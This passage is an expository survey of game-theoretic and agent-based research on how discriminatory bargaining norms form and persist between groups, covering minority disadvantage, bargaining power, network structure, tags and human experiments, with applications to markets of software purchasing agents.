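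*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) models deviation as partly deliberate. An agent deviates in its group's favour with probability ε and against it with the smaller probability ε^ι, where ι measures how deliberate deviation is. An unequal contract that would lose under the standard model becomes stochastically stable if ι and the relative size of the disadvantaged group both exceed certain thresholds. With the payoffs in the table, ι must exceed 5/3, so if agents deviate in their group's favour in 10% of decisions, they must deviate against it in fewer than about 2%.

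The unequal contract need not be efficient, either. If it gave 70 to Blue agents and only 20 to Orange ones, it would waste a tenth of what the equal contract produces. With fully deliberate deviation, the unequal contract would still be the stable one if Orange agents outnumbered Blue agents by more than about 22%. In the extreme case that Bowles and Naidu consider, a contract of the same total value that gives the poorer class next to nothing can be the stable one if that class makes up over 60% of the population. These results contradict the standard model's reassuring conclusion, since a majority that gets less may be no better off in the long run.

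Unequal conventions can also last between groups of equal size. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, give an example with two such groups and three possible contracts, which pay 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. When people deviate from the convention at random, the groups settle on 12 and 20, which gives each a third of the most it could get. When people deviate deliberately, the groups settle on 5 and 60 because that contract has the largest product of payoffs, even though one group gets twelve times as much as the other.

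This makes less difference in the division game, where the group that would gain from ending a norm is already the one that can end it most easily, Orange agents by asking for half or Blue agents by demanding 70. Naidu and colleagues note that random and deliberate deviation select the same outcome in that game. Group size still matters in their version, in which agents respond to the whole other group rather than a short list of partners. Ending the unequal norm takes 2/7 of Orange agents and ending the equal one takes 2/5 of Blue agents, so the unequal norm becomes the stable one if the Orange group is more than 1.4 times as large as the Blue group.

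Some experimental evidence suggests that people deviate deliberately. Hwang and colleagues cite a coordination experiment by Lim and Neary (2016), in which participants departed from their best reply 2.25% of the time when it was also their preferred option and 20.85% of the time when it was not. In the model, those rates give an ι of about 2.4, above the 5/3 in the example. The comparison is rough because the theorems apply when deviations are very rare, and participants deviated about one time in five when their best reply was not their preferred option. The experiment is also weak evidence about software. A purchasing agent built to maximise its own profit has no reason to give up deals for the sake of other Orange agents, so random error may better describe its deviations unless its owner or its own reasoning gives it a group to care about.

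The historical evidence is suggestive but harder to weigh. Hwang and colleagues count 191 individual refusals of labour service on one English manor between 1353 and 1403, compared with 21 between 1288 and 1339. The Black Death sharply reduced the number of peasants between those two periods, and serfdom disappeared over the following decades without a law to abolish it. That fits a model in which a smaller group finds it easier to upset a norm, but the plague also made labour scarce, which would have strengthened the peasants' bargaining position anyway. Bowles and Naidu report that the real wages of black gold miners in South Africa did not rise between 1910 and 1970, despite labour shortages and large gains in productivity. Employers began to raise pay and promote black workers after the strikes of the 1970s and 1980s, before the constitutional negotiations of the 1990s. This is good evidence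 that workers' defiance can change what employers find worthwhile, but weaker evidence that convention alone had kept wages down, because the state had been enforcing apartheid by law.

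## How group size, bargaining power and learning speed decide who gets less

When two groups are alike in every respect, chance decides which of them a discriminatory norm will disadvantage. But if one group is smaller, has worse alternatives when a deal fails, or keeps shorter records, then in the models it is more likely to get less.

### How a minority learns to ask for less

Suppose a market has 90 Blue purchasing agents and 10 Orange ones, and each trades with random partners. An Orange agent has a Blue partner in about 91% of its trades, while a Blue agent has an Orange partner in 10%. By the time a typical Blue agent has traded with Orange agents ten times, a typical Orange agent has traded with Blue agents about 90 times.

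At first nobody knows what to expect, and demands are more or less random. If the possible demands are 40, 50 and 60, and a partner is equally likely to make any of them, then asking for 40 earns 40 on average, asking for 50 earns about 33 and asking for 60 earns 20. The lowest demand is therefore the best choice for both groups, but Orange agents learn this much sooner. By the time Blue agents have enough experience with Orange agents to learn from, most of those partners have asked for 40, and the best reply to 40 is 60. As more Blue agents demand 60, Orange agents have even more reason to ask for 40, so the discriminatory norm becomes established.

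Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, gave the name "cultural Red King effect" to the tendency of the group that adapts faster, often the minority, to end up with the smaller share. The name comes from biology, where Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in 2003 that when two species benefit each other, the one that evolves more slowly can benefit more. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, compares the effect to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because only the other driver can still swerve.

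Bruner's agents copy successful members of their own group, and success depends on all their deals. When 90% of agents are Blue and 10% are Orange, only a tenth of a Blue agent's deals are with Orange agents, so a more successful way of dealing with them spreads slowly among the Blues. Orange agents learn how to deal with Blues faster because those deals make up nine-tenths of their total. When agents could demand 40, 50 or 60 and the groups were equal in size, nearly 60% of Bruner's simulations ended in equal division, and each group got the smaller share in half of the rest. With a minority of 1%, the minority got the smaller share in about 62% of simulations and the majority in fewer than 7%.

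### What speed does to the outcome

To isolate the effect of speed, O'Connor uses a model in which two groups deal only with each other and one adapts faster by a fixed multiple. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of Orange agents that make demand *i*, and *y*ᵢ the share of Blue agents that do. Let *u*ᵢ(*y*) be the average payoff from making demand *i* against the current mix of Blue agents. If Orange agents adapt *s* times as fast, the two-population replicator equations are:

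d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *s* · *x*ᵢ · [*u*ᵢ(*y*) − Σⱼ *x*ⱼ*u*ⱼ(*y*)]

d*y*ᵢ/d*t* = *y*ᵢ · [*u*ᵢ(*x*) − Σⱼ *y*ⱼ*u*ⱼ(*x*)]

The expression in brackets is the payoff from demand *i* minus the group's average payoff. The multiplier *s* changes each convention's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting mixes that lead to it, but does not change which conventions are stable.

A game with only two demands, 40 and 60, shows how. Asking for 40 always earns 40. Asking for 60 earns 60 times the share of the other group that asks for 40, so 40 is the better demand as long as that share is below two-thirds. What happens next depends on where the groups start:

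- If fewer than two-thirds of each group ask for 40, both groups move toward 40. Once the faster group passes two-thirds, the slower one does better by asking for 60, and the faster group is left with the smaller share.
- If more than two-thirds of each group ask for 40, both groups move toward 60. The faster group gets there first and keeps the larger share.
- If the groups start on opposite sides of two-thirds, the outcome is already settled and speed makes no difference.

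If all starting mixes are equally likely, speed hurts the faster group in up to four-ninths of cases and helps it in at most one-ninth. Each group gets the smaller share from half of the starting mixes when both adapt equally fast, but a group that adapts three times as fast as the other gets it from about 56%. That figure approaches but never exceeds two-thirds as *s* grows. O'Connor, who plots a similar game for *s* = 1 and *s* = 3, notes that the effect is always limited in models of this kind.

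The majority's advantage has no such ceiling when agents learn from memory. O'Connor used the model of Axtell and colleagues with 20 agents, who started with empty memories that could hold ten entries, made no mistakes and could demand 45, 50 or 55. O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations, varying the majority's share of the population from 50% to 90%. As the majority grew, equal division became less common, and the majority eventually became almost certain to get the larger share.

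In a version where agents made random demands 10% of the time, the majority still held the advantage more of the time. But that result assumes that agents deviate by accident. If they deviate deliberately, as in Bowles and Naidu's models, a small group can more easily overturn a norm that disadvantages it. A minority may therefore be more likely to end up disadvantaged by a convention, but also more able to change it if its members resist deliberately.

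### When the minority comes out ahead

Adapting quickly disadvantages a group only if its members first learn to ask for less. When the unequal splits are extreme, the minority does better the smaller it is. This effect is called the cultural Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

The table shows what each demand earns on average against a partner who chooses at random. The last column gives O'Connor's result for each set of demands.

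| Possible demands | Low earns | Medium earns | High earns | Who gains as the majority grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 50, 55 | 45 | 33 | 18 | Majority |
| 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 33 | 20 | Majority |
| 30, 50, 70 | 30 | 33 | 23 | Majority |
| 20, 50, 80 | 20 | 33 | 27 | Minority |
| 10, 50, 90 | 10 | 33 | 30 | Minority |

The majority gains when demanding Low earns more than demanding High, and the minority gains when it earns less. By this arithmetic, the advantage switches at a low demand of 25. If Low is only 20, an agent that knows nothing about its partner does better on average by demanding 80 than by demanding 20. Orange agents learn this first, and Blue agents then learn to settle for 20.

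The Red Queen effect, which favors the minority, is weaker than the Red King effect, because Medium (demanding half) earns the most in these games. When agents could demand 20, 50 or 80, equal division was the most common outcome at every group size O'Connor tried, and the minority's advantage was small.

Minorities can do better still when the two sides must agree and there is no safe option. Suppose Blue and Orange agents can trade only if they use the same message format, and each group prefers its own. If an Orange agent expects Blue partners to use the two formats equally often, it does best with its own, so Orange agents settle on it quickly and Blue agents later adapt. Bruner simulated a similar game in which two groups prefer different meeting places. A minority of 5% got its preferred place in over 64% of simulations.

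*Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) found that majorities have the advantage in the hawk-dove game when conflict is severe. This fits the same logic, since a damaging fight makes backing down the better choice against an unknown partner.

### Why the advantage usually goes to the majority

O'Connor found three realistic changes that strengthen the Red King effect and can turn a Red Queen effect back against the minority.

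One is risk aversion, which means that each additional unit is worth less to an agent than the one before. O'Connor models this by valuing a share of *x* tenths at 3 ln(*x* + 1). With demands of 20, 50 and 80, High earns more money than Low on average (27 compared with 20), but its average value is only 2.2, compared with 3.3 for Low. The minority therefore again learns first to ask for less, and in O'Connor's simulations its advantage in this game became a disadvantage. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more risk-averse, which would make the effect worse for poor minorities than for rich ones. A purchasing agent told by its owner to avoid failed deals would behave similarly.

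Suspicion of outsiders also hurts the minority more, even when both groups are equally suspicious. In this version, an agent that has never met anyone from the other group opens by demanding High with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. After that, it makes its best reply as usual. Suppose there are 18 Blue agents and two Orange ones, and everyone opens with High. The Orange agents face opening demands from all 18 Blue agents, but at most two Blue agents face one from an Orange agent, because each Orange agent makes only one. The Orange agents learn to ask for Low, so most Blue agents first meet an Orange agent that asks for Low.

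When agents could demand 30, 50 or 70 and the majority made up 90% of the population, increasing suspicion led to the majority getting 70 in about 85% of simulations, up from 20%. Here, mild in-group favouritism on both sides turned into a norm that discriminated against the minority.

The third change adds an existing norm. O'Connor's example is a workplace that a few members of a disadvantaged group have just entered, as when women first joined the legal profession. Majority agents demand High and minority agents demand Low with some probability when they first meet someone from the other group. Minority agents quickly adapt to this discrimination, whereas slower learners might hold out until the majority changed. Software agents could start with such expectations if their models learned them from human negotiations.

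All of this requires the minority to adapt faster, which may not happen. Bruner found no Red King effect when the same fraction of each group switched to its best reply in each period, because both groups then adapted at the same speed. The effect would return if the same number of agents switched in each group, since that would be a larger fraction of the minority. It should disappear if the Blue and Orange platforms updated all their agents on one schedule, using data from the whole market. The effect also depends on agents reading tags correctly. With a minority of 25%, Bruner found that it lasted only while agents correctly identified their partner's group more than 95% of the time. With more errors, equal division became overwhelmingly likely.

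### What each side can fall back on

Group size cannot explain apartheid, but a difference in power could. Models usually represent power by the disagreement point, the payoff a party receives if bargaining fails. For example, a purchasing agent loses little when a deal falls through if it has a second supplier lined up, but loses the whole gain if it has no alternative.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash argued that rational bargainers would choose the split that maximises

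(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two sides' payoffs and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their disagreement points. If the shares add up to 100, the first side gets 50 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2. A side that can fall back on 20 when the other has nothing would therefore get 60. According to LaCroix and O'Connor, Young proved that two populations learning to play the demand game reach the same split in the very long run.

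In the learning models, power changes which demand is the best reply. The Orange agent described earlier, which remembered five Highs, three Mediums and two Lows, asked for 30 because it got nothing from failed deals. If it got 20 from a failed deal, Medium would be worth 35 and both Low and High 30, so it would ask for Medium, which is half. The share of remembered Highs at which an agent stops asking for half would rise from 40% to two-thirds.

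Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, applied this idea to academics who divide the work and credit for joint projects. A senior researcher may have less to lose if a project fails, or may gain more from working alone. They found that the less powerful partner can end up disadvantaged. O'Connor later explained that powerful agents have little reason to adopt low demands, so they move toward them more slowly, and this slowness helps them as it helps majorities. Chance events early in learning can still favour the weaker group.

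A whole group can gain a bargaining advantage when only a few of its members are powerful. LaCroix and O'Connor simulated two groups of five and gave one agent a higher disagreement point, which is the payoff an agent gets if bargaining fails. The higher it was, the more often that agent's whole group got the larger share. Members of the other group make a fifth of their cross-group deals with the powerful agent, and they apply what they learn there to everyone with the same tag.

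The effect weakens when agents can treat partners as individuals. In one version, agents met at random for 100 rounds and then stayed with one partner. When the powerful agents could fall back on 45 out of 100, 90% of them came to demand High. Only 31% of the other members of their group did, about twice as many as without any difference in power. When agents kept one partner from the start, the other members gained nothing.

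The visibility of a group's powerful members can matter as much as their number. LaCroix and O'Connor also gave both groups the same number of powerful members but let those in one group influence more of the other group's memories. The group with more influence gained the advantage. In a market of purchasing agents, a few large, well-supplied Blue buyers that everyone deals with could give the same advantage to small Blue buyers that have no alternatives.

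Advantages can also compound. In models O'Connor describes, a group that does well in bargaining becomes richer, which raises its disagreement point (what it gets if bargaining fails) the next time. One group always ended up persistently ahead in these models, and an initial difference in power was very likely to become permanent. The disadvantaged group here faces both a convention and a real difference in power, so changing expectations alone would address only part of the cause.

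People and agents can also belong to several groups at once. In *The Emergence of Intersectional Disadvantage*, O'Connor, Bright and Bruner (2018) simulated agents with overlapping identities, partly because surveys rarely include enough people from each combination of groups. O'Connor reports that agents who belonged to both a minority and a less powerful group could expect significantly lower payoffs.

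### Longer memories

A group can also adapt slowly because it remembers more. In another 1993 paper, which O'Connor summarises, Young let agents consult records of past bargaining and gave one group more records than the other. A few unusual demands make up a smaller part of a long record, so the group with more information is less likely to change its behaviour in response to the other side's mistakes, and in the long run it gets more.

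When agents can choose among many finely spaced demands, the long-run split approaches the Nash bargaining solution, weighted by each group's memory length. If neither side is risk-averse or has anything to fall back on, a group that remembers twice as much as the other gets two-thirds. When memories vary within a group, the shortest one determines the group's share. One Orange agent with a short log could therefore weaken every Orange agent's position, although the result applies only over the very long periods that stochastic stability describes.

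O'Connor compares longer memory to better education or membership in a club whose members share what they know. Gallo reached a similar result for groups whose members have more connections, and found in an experiment that less connected groups earned less on average.

### Experiments with people

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) tested the Red King effect directly in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*. They recruited 112 people for 14 sessions of eight, ten online and four in a laboratory. Each session had a minority of two and a majority of six. Participants played up to 100 rounds, only against members of the other group. Minority members played in every round, while each majority member played in about a third of them.

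In each round, two players each chose 4 or 6 out of a total of 10, and neither got anything if both chose 6. The researchers left out the equal split because people find it so attractive. They also did not tell participants about the groups, so that nobody would respond to group labels.

In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose the low demand about equally often. In the last 20, the minority chose it 69% of the time and the majority 50%. Since a player who asks for 4 gets 2 less than a partner who asks for 6, that difference reduced minority members' take by about 0.38 per deal, or nearly 4% of the amount at stake. The minority chose the low demand more often than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions. In simulations with the same group sizes, the majority came out ahead 65% of the time, so the model did not predict a majority advantage in every session.

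The evidence is modest. The difference had a p-value of 0.04 in a test for an effect in the predicted direction, but a test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.08. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive because the experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. The result supports the claim that more frequent interaction leads people to ask for less, but it cannot show that a minority would end up disadvantaged when an equal split is available or when people know which group their partner belongs to.

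Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, is more sceptical about using the Red King models to explain sexism and racism in academic collaborations. Feiten considers three defences of the models: that they resemble the real situation, that experiments confirm them and that they show how discrimination could arise. In Feiten's view, none of these gives the models strong support. This objection is strongest against the claim that group size caused a particular inequality. It is weaker for a new population of software agents, because researchers could vary the group sizes and measure the effect.

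Experiments show more clearly that splitting people into two groups can produce a hierarchy. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2010), people played the hawk-dove game continuously for 120 seconds at a time. When everyone played in a single population, they settled close to the predicted mix of hawks and doves. When the same people were split into two populations, each playing only against the other, they moved toward a very unequal outcome in which one side played hawk and the other dove.

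The experiment by Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis added the visible red and blue labels described earlier. It had 640 participants, mostly students in Sydney, in sessions of 16 to 26. Participants drew their colours from a pack of cards that an instructor had shuffled in front of them, so they knew the colours were random. After each round, the screen showed how each colour had behaved on average. In 15 of the 16 sessions that began with the hawk-dove game, one colour became dominant, after an average of about 16 rounds.

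Eight other sessions began with a version of the game that added a third option. If both players chose it, each earned 3, which was more than the 2 a hawk earned against a dove, but a player who chose hawk against the third option earned 4. A colour hierarchy formed in only one of these sessions.

The groups that had started with the ordinary hawk-dove game later played this version too, and their hierarchies survived. In the last 11 rounds, 81% of meetings between the colours paired a hawk with a dove. Members of the disadvantaged colour cooperated in about 90% of their meetings with one another, while members of the advantaged colour did so in only 4% of theirs, and in 51% both players chose hawk. These figures imply that the disadvantaged colour earned more overall in those rounds, about 1.2 Australian dollars per round compared with less than 0.8, even though it kept giving way to the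 other colour.

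## Which interaction structures keep discrimination stable

In the Sydney experiment, members of the disadvantaged colour could make up for their losses only because they also met one another. How much a group loses under a discriminatory norm, and how long the norm lasts, therefore depend on who meets whom. Both also depend on whom agents copy and on how easily agents can change or misread tags.

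### Strangers and regular partners

Random matching protects a norm because it spreads one agent's resistance over many partners. Suppose instead that a Blue agent deals with the same Orange partner every week, so that all 20 entries on its list come from that partner. If the partner asks for half six times in a row, the Blue agent switches. The Orange agent gives up 30 in each of the six failed deals, or 180 in all, but it then earns 20 more per deal than before and recovers the loss after nine deals.

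An agent that considers only its next deal would not deliberately hold out for better terms. But random demands can start the same change that holding out would, and regular partners can complete it because they meet each other many times in a row, which randomly matched agents almost never do.

Axtell and colleagues note that a large population can do much less to slow a change of norm when agents interact within neighbourhoods, because a local switch involves only a few agents. They add that agents behave quite differently in such models, since they keep meeting the same partners and memory plays no essential role.

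In a simple version, each agent has fixed neighbours and makes whichever demand would earn the most against their last demands. Under the 70/30 norm, a Blue agent with three Orange neighbours earns 210 per round. If one of them starts asking for half, demanding 70 earns the Blue agent 140 and asking for half earns 150, so it switches to half. With four Orange neighbours, two would have to ask for half before it switched. Equality can also break down quickly in small neighbourhoods. If an agent has two neighbours who both ask for half and one starts demanding 70, the agent switches to asking for 30, because that earns 60 and asking for half earns 50.

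### Why links can work against a minority

Fixed links can also affect which group loses. Rubin and O'Connor (2018), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, placed 20 to 100 agents on random networks, where each bargained with every agent it was linked to. In each round, an agent had a 10% chance of switching to the demand that would have earned it most against its current partners. The two groups most often split equally with each other, but a significant share of runs ended in a discriminatory norm. When agents could demand 40, 50 or 60, a small minority was more likely than the majority to end up with 40.

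This happens because every link between the groups has one end in each, so members of the smaller group have more of them on average. In Rubin and O'Connor's example, 10 majority agents and five minority agents share 10 such links, which gives each majority agent one and each minority agent two. An agent with one partner does best to demand whatever that partner leaves. If first demands are random, its best reply is equally likely to be Low, Medium or High. An agent with two partners has to choose one demand for both, which changes the odds:

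| Possible demands | Low is best | Medium is best | High is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 60 | 5 in 9 | 3 in 9 | 1 in 9 |
| 30, 50, 70 | 3 in 9 | 3 in 9 | 3 in 9 |
| 10, 50, 90 | 1 in 9 | 5 in 9 | 3 in 9 |

Rubin and O'Connor worked out the top and bottom rows, and the middle row follows from the same arithmetic. With demands of 40, 50 and 60, minority agents mostly start by asking for 40, and majority agents learn to demand 60. With 10, 50 and 90, minority agents mostly start by asking for 50, and majority agents learn to do the same. With 30, 50 and 70, an agent with two partners faces the same odds as an agent with one, so having more links makes no difference in this example. This fits O'Connor's summary that minorities are more likely to lose out on networks when the low demand is above 30.

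All agents in this model revise their demands equally often, so the result does not depend on the minority learning faster. Rubin and O'Connor also varied how likely links across groups were, from half to twice as likely as links within groups. This did not change which group tended to lose, because agents choose their demands for the two groups separately.

### When agents choose their partners

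An Orange agent that gets 50 from Orange partners and 30 from Blue ones would rather deal with its own group. Rubin and O'Connor held a discriminatory norm fixed and let agents choose their partners, up to a maximum number of links. Either partner could end a link, but both had to agree to a new one.

At first, agents accepted any partner, because a poor deal was better than none. Once minority agents had no free links, they replaced majority partners with minority ones, and majority agents turned to one another. As long as the minority had enough members to fill its links, at least 95% of links ended up within groups across a wide range of settings, so the norm still existed but disadvantaged hardly anyone.

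This escape works because each agent can keep only a limited number of links. An agent with spare capacity has no reason to refuse 30 from a Blue partner, since it can take that deal and every Orange deal too. A purchasing agent that can run thousands of negotiations at once is closer to this situation than an academic with room for three projects, so it might never leave its Blue partners.

Leaving also requires a good enough alternative. If all the buyers are Orange and all the sellers are Blue, no Orange agent can trade within its own group. Even when it can, deals with the other group may be worth more. At a 30% share, an Orange agent gets more than 50 from a Blue partner once their deal produces more than about 167. Rubin and O'Connor discuss a real case in which funding bodies give larger grants to diverse research teams. The extra money leads the groups to collaborate again, but it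 also makes minority researchers willing to accept an unequal share.

When agents could change both their partners and their demands, the groups usually separated only partly. Unfair links tended to break while fair ones survived, and the groups generally separated more in runs with more discrimination. Majority agents that lost all their minority partners stopped revising their demands toward the minority, so some kept a demand of 60. If a new platform later brought the groups together, these agents would start by demanding 60.

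Rubin and O'Connor connect these results to studies that found women were less likely than men to collaborate and more likely to work with other women. The pattern fits their model, but they acknowledge that people may instead prefer working with others like themselves.

### Whom agents learn from

Many of the imitation models assume that agents copy only their own group. O'Connor points out that discriminatory norms can form without this, since the agents in Axtell and colleagues' model learn from their own deals and don't copy anyone. But when agents do copy others, copying only their own group helps keep a norm in place.

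Suppose the groups are the same size, so that Blue agents average 60 and Orange agents 40. An Orange agent that compares itself only with other Orange agents sees nobody doing better. If it compares itself with everyone, it may copy the more successful Blue rule, which is to ask its own group for half and the other group for 70. As long as Blue agents still demand 70, the Orange agent then gets nothing from them and its average falls to 25, but the Blue agents' demands also fail more often. If everyone eventually followed one such rule, the groups could avoid failed deals and waste only by asking each other for half.

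Stability also depends on what agents copy. If they copy the full convention, such as "Blue gets 70 and Orange gets 30", they learn how members of both groups are supposed to act, so they can copy it from either group without disturbing the norm. Language-model agents could pass on such a rule in written notes, and sharing those notes between the groups would then reinforce the norm.

Saunders (2022), in *When is Similarity-biased Social Learning Adaptive?*, modelled when a habit of learning mainly from one's own group would evolve. By O'Connor's account, Saunders found the habit most useful and most stable when partners need to do different things, as in the division of labour. O'Connor notes that bargaining is similar, because every efficient split except the equal one requires different demands. Under a discriminatory norm, an Orange agent gets more useful lessons from other Orange agents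 than from Blue ones, so unequal norms, social categories and learning from one's own group may stabilise one another.

Saunders, however, is cautious about the general claim, because small changes to the assumptions about social roles, starting conditions or population structure can make the explanation fail. Smaldino (2026), in *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, proposes that people prefer to copy whichever group knows more about local conditions, which could sometimes be a group other than their own.

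Beliefs about what each group is good at can also keep groups in different roles. In the simulations in *Agent-based models of the cultural evolution of occupational gender roles* (Cross, Boothroyd and Jefferson, 2023), agents who shared a belief that innate ability might differ by gender sorted themselves into different roles by gender, even when the genders performed equally well. Making it easier to change roles reduced the separation, and forcing agents to spend longer trying different roles removed it. These simulations concern jobs, not bargaining, but they suggest that groups can stay separated because agents experiment too little.

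### Tags that agents can change

A discriminatory norm also depends on the disadvantaged agents keeping their tag. Suppose that a share *q* of a large population belongs to the upper group and that partners meet at random. Everyone gets 50 from members of their own group. Across groups, upper members get 70 and lower members get 30. The averages are:

- Upper group: 50*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 70 − 20*q*
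- Lower group: 30*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 − 20*q*

The gap is 20 for any value of *q*. If half the population is in the upper group, the averages are 60 and 40. If 90% is, they are 52 and 32. Agents in the lower group therefore gain by switching no matter how many have already switched. If switching is free, they continue until everyone has the same tag and gets 50.

The population's average stays at 50, so switchers gain at other agents' expense. In a population of 100, each switch lowers everyone else's average by about 0.2. If the groups start out equal in size, the original upper members' average falls from 60 to 50, which gives them a reason to prevent switching.

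Cost can also keep Orange agents from moving to the Blue platform. If a company spends $2,000 to move and then gets $20 more of the $100 gain from each deal, it recovers the cost after 100 deals, or five months at 20 deals a month. If the Blue platform also costs over $20 more per deal to use, Orange agents do better to stay where they are.

An agent that moves to the Blue platform gets a new tag, but to raise its average payoff it must also learn to make the same demands as Blue agents. If it kept asking Blue agents for 30 and Orange agents for 50, it would still average 50 − 20*q*.

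Popa-Wyatt and colleagues simulated agents that occasionally copied a tag from a member of either group. Equal division was much more common than with fixed tags, even when one group was stronger, meaning it had a higher disagreement point. When only the weaker group could change tags, its members took on the stronger group's tag, and equal division was again likely. When only the stronger group could change tags, it stayed distinct and tended to get the larger share.

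In the simulations in *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism* (Bright, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), agents usually copied their own group. Giving them a 1% chance of copying the tag and demands of someone in the other group instead eliminated discrimination between tags.

Part of that result follows from the definition, because agents cannot discriminate between tags once they all have the same one. In some runs where all agents came to share a tag, the originally powerful agents all demanded two-thirds and the others all demanded one-third. Everyone had the same expected payoff, but it was only about a third of the resource, because powerful agents clashed with one another.

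Both sets of simulations began with random demands, so they mainly show that changeable tags can stop a norm from forming. The arithmetic suggests that changeable tags would also undo an established norm if switching is easy and agents are willing. People are often unwilling to switch, and Bright and colleagues accept that they may have many reasons to keep an identity that costs them money.

### Tags that agents misread

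Misreading tags can also weaken a norm, but the effect depends on whose tags agents misread. Under the 70/30 norm, a deal fails if a partner mistakes a Blue agent for an Orange one. An Orange partner asks for 50 while the Blue agent demands 70, or a Blue partner demands 70 while the Blue agent asks for 50. If a partner instead mistakes an Orange agent for a Blue one, one side asks for 50 and the other for 30, so the deal goes through with 20 unclaimed.

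If Orange partners misread a Blue agent's tag with probability *e*, the Blue agent earns an average of 70(1 − *e*) from them by demanding 70 and always earns 50 by asking for half. Asking for half is therefore better once *e* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. An Orange agent does better to ask for half only if its Blue partners mistake it for Blue more than 60% of the time. Confusion about the advantaged group's tags therefore unsettles the norm at a much lower error rate than confusion about the disadvantaged group's tags.

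Popa-Wyatt and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations where one group had more bargaining power. Inequality could persist despite some uncertainty about who belonged to the weaker group, but it disappeared quickly when agents could not reliably identify the powerful group. When tags identified both groups perfectly, the powerful group got the larger share in more than 70% of runs, and about 20% ended in equal division. With most combinations of less reliable tags, equal division was highly likely.

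In another of their models, tags varied along a scale, as accents and signs of age do. Agents treated anyone similar enough to themselves as part of their own group. Unequal outcomes were more likely in runs where the two groups' tags stayed far apart. A market that prints the hosting platform on every message removes this ambiguity about who belongs to which group.

### Who decides which marks count

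The advantaged group benefits from tags that are clear and hard to change. A Blue agent loses 20 whenever it mistakes an Orange partner for a Blue one, because it asks for 50 when it could have had 70. It also loses a little every time an Orange agent switches its tag to Blue.

Bright and colleagues use this incentive to support the theory of racial capitalism, which holds that racial hierarchy helped capitalist economies survive and spread. They argue that race suits a powerful group because its markers are easy to see, hard to change and passed from parent to child. Laws sometimes strengthened these properties. In European colonies, sumptuary laws restricted the clothes and jewellery members of dominated racial groups could wear, which made it harder to blur racial lines. In the United States, the "one drop rule" classified anyone with any Black ancestry as Black, which prevented the mixed-race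 children of slave owners from inheriting their white parents' property or status.

A group can come to rely on such marks without anyone planning it. In one of the models, members of a powerful group could identify the weaker group by either of two marks, such as skin colour or height. One mark was always accurate, while the other sometimes led them to mistake an outsider for one of their own. Agents copied more successful members of their group. The less accurate the second mark was, the fewer powerful agents used it, especially when their power advantage was large. They used the accurate mark instead, so discrimination did not decrease. An inaccurate mark therefore protects the weaker group only if there is no more accurate one. Bright and colleagues report that powerful agents also learned to prefer a fixed mark to a changeable one.

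The model assumes that one group has more power and that the weaker group always identifies others correctly. It shows how a powerful group could learn to use clear, permanent marks, but the claim that this happened with race depends on historical evidence.

Other marks could play the same role. Bright and colleagues imagine a society that tests children once, shows the scores to employers and lets well-placed parents get their children into better schools. The scores would be visible, permanent and, in effect, inherited. A marketplace would create a similar mark, though not necessarily an inherited one, if it gave each software agent a permanent rating and showed it to every partner.

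| Structure | Effect on a discriminatory norm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random matching in a large population | Stabilises | One holdout barely changes what others expect |
| A few regular partners | Makes it easier to end, but also easier to start | One or two agents can change a neighbour's best reply |
| More cross-group links per minority agent | Can turn it against the minority | A low demand is more often the best reply to several partners |
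| Free choice of partners | Reduces its reach | Disadvantaged agents leave if links are scarce and their own group offers better deals |
| Copying only one's own group | Stabilises | The groups keep making different demands |
| Tags that are cheap to change | Weakens | Switching up always pays |
| Ambiguous tags on the advantaged group | Weakens quickly | High demands often lead to failed deals |
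| Ambiguous tags on the disadvantaged group | Weakens more slowly | Deals still succeed despite the mistake |
| Several marks for a powerful group to choose from | Stabilises | Its members learn to use the clearest and most permanent one |

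## How populations of trained AI agents settle on conventions and roles

The agents in the bargaining models follow rules that researchers wrote, such as making the best reply to the last 20 demands. Companies instead train their agents, and one cannot tell from the training how a thousand copies will treat one another. Researchers could test this directly by giving trained agents meaningless tags, having them play the Nash demand game repeatedly and checking whether agents with one tag end up with 30. None of the studies described here did this with language-model agents. Each covers part of the process, and the best evidence concerns conventions in which nobody loses.

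### Agents that learn by trial and error

The earlier evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different actions and increasingly repeats the ones that earn most. In *The emergence of social inequality*, Oliveira (2023) placed 120 such agents around a table. Each agent divided a ten-slice pie with its two neighbours and had to ask both for the same number of slices. An agent's wealth determined how much it added to each pie. All agents started with the same wealth, and after the first 1,000 of 3,000 rounds, Oliveira let each agent's wealth follow its earnings.

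The agents used about 98% of what there was to share, but almost all finished with between 0.4 and 1.5 times their initial wealth. Equal splits would have left everyone with the wealth they started with. Inequality can therefore arise from an equal start among agents that learn from scratch. These agents had no tags, however, so the inequality was between individuals, not groups. Oliveira also studied societies with classes, but built the classes in. The learning rule probably helps inequality last, because agents experiment less over time. By the final round, an agent tries a random demand less than 1% of the time, so one that gets little rarely tries a different demand.

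*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that could see a group marker. Six players, coloured purple or teal, paired up to row boats across a river, and a crossing went well only if both rowed properly. Each player also had a badge that identified it individually. The researchers trained each learner among 20 fixed programs, half of which rowed well, and varied how closely colour correlated with good rowing. They then tested the learner with new partners whose colour was unrelated to how they rowed.

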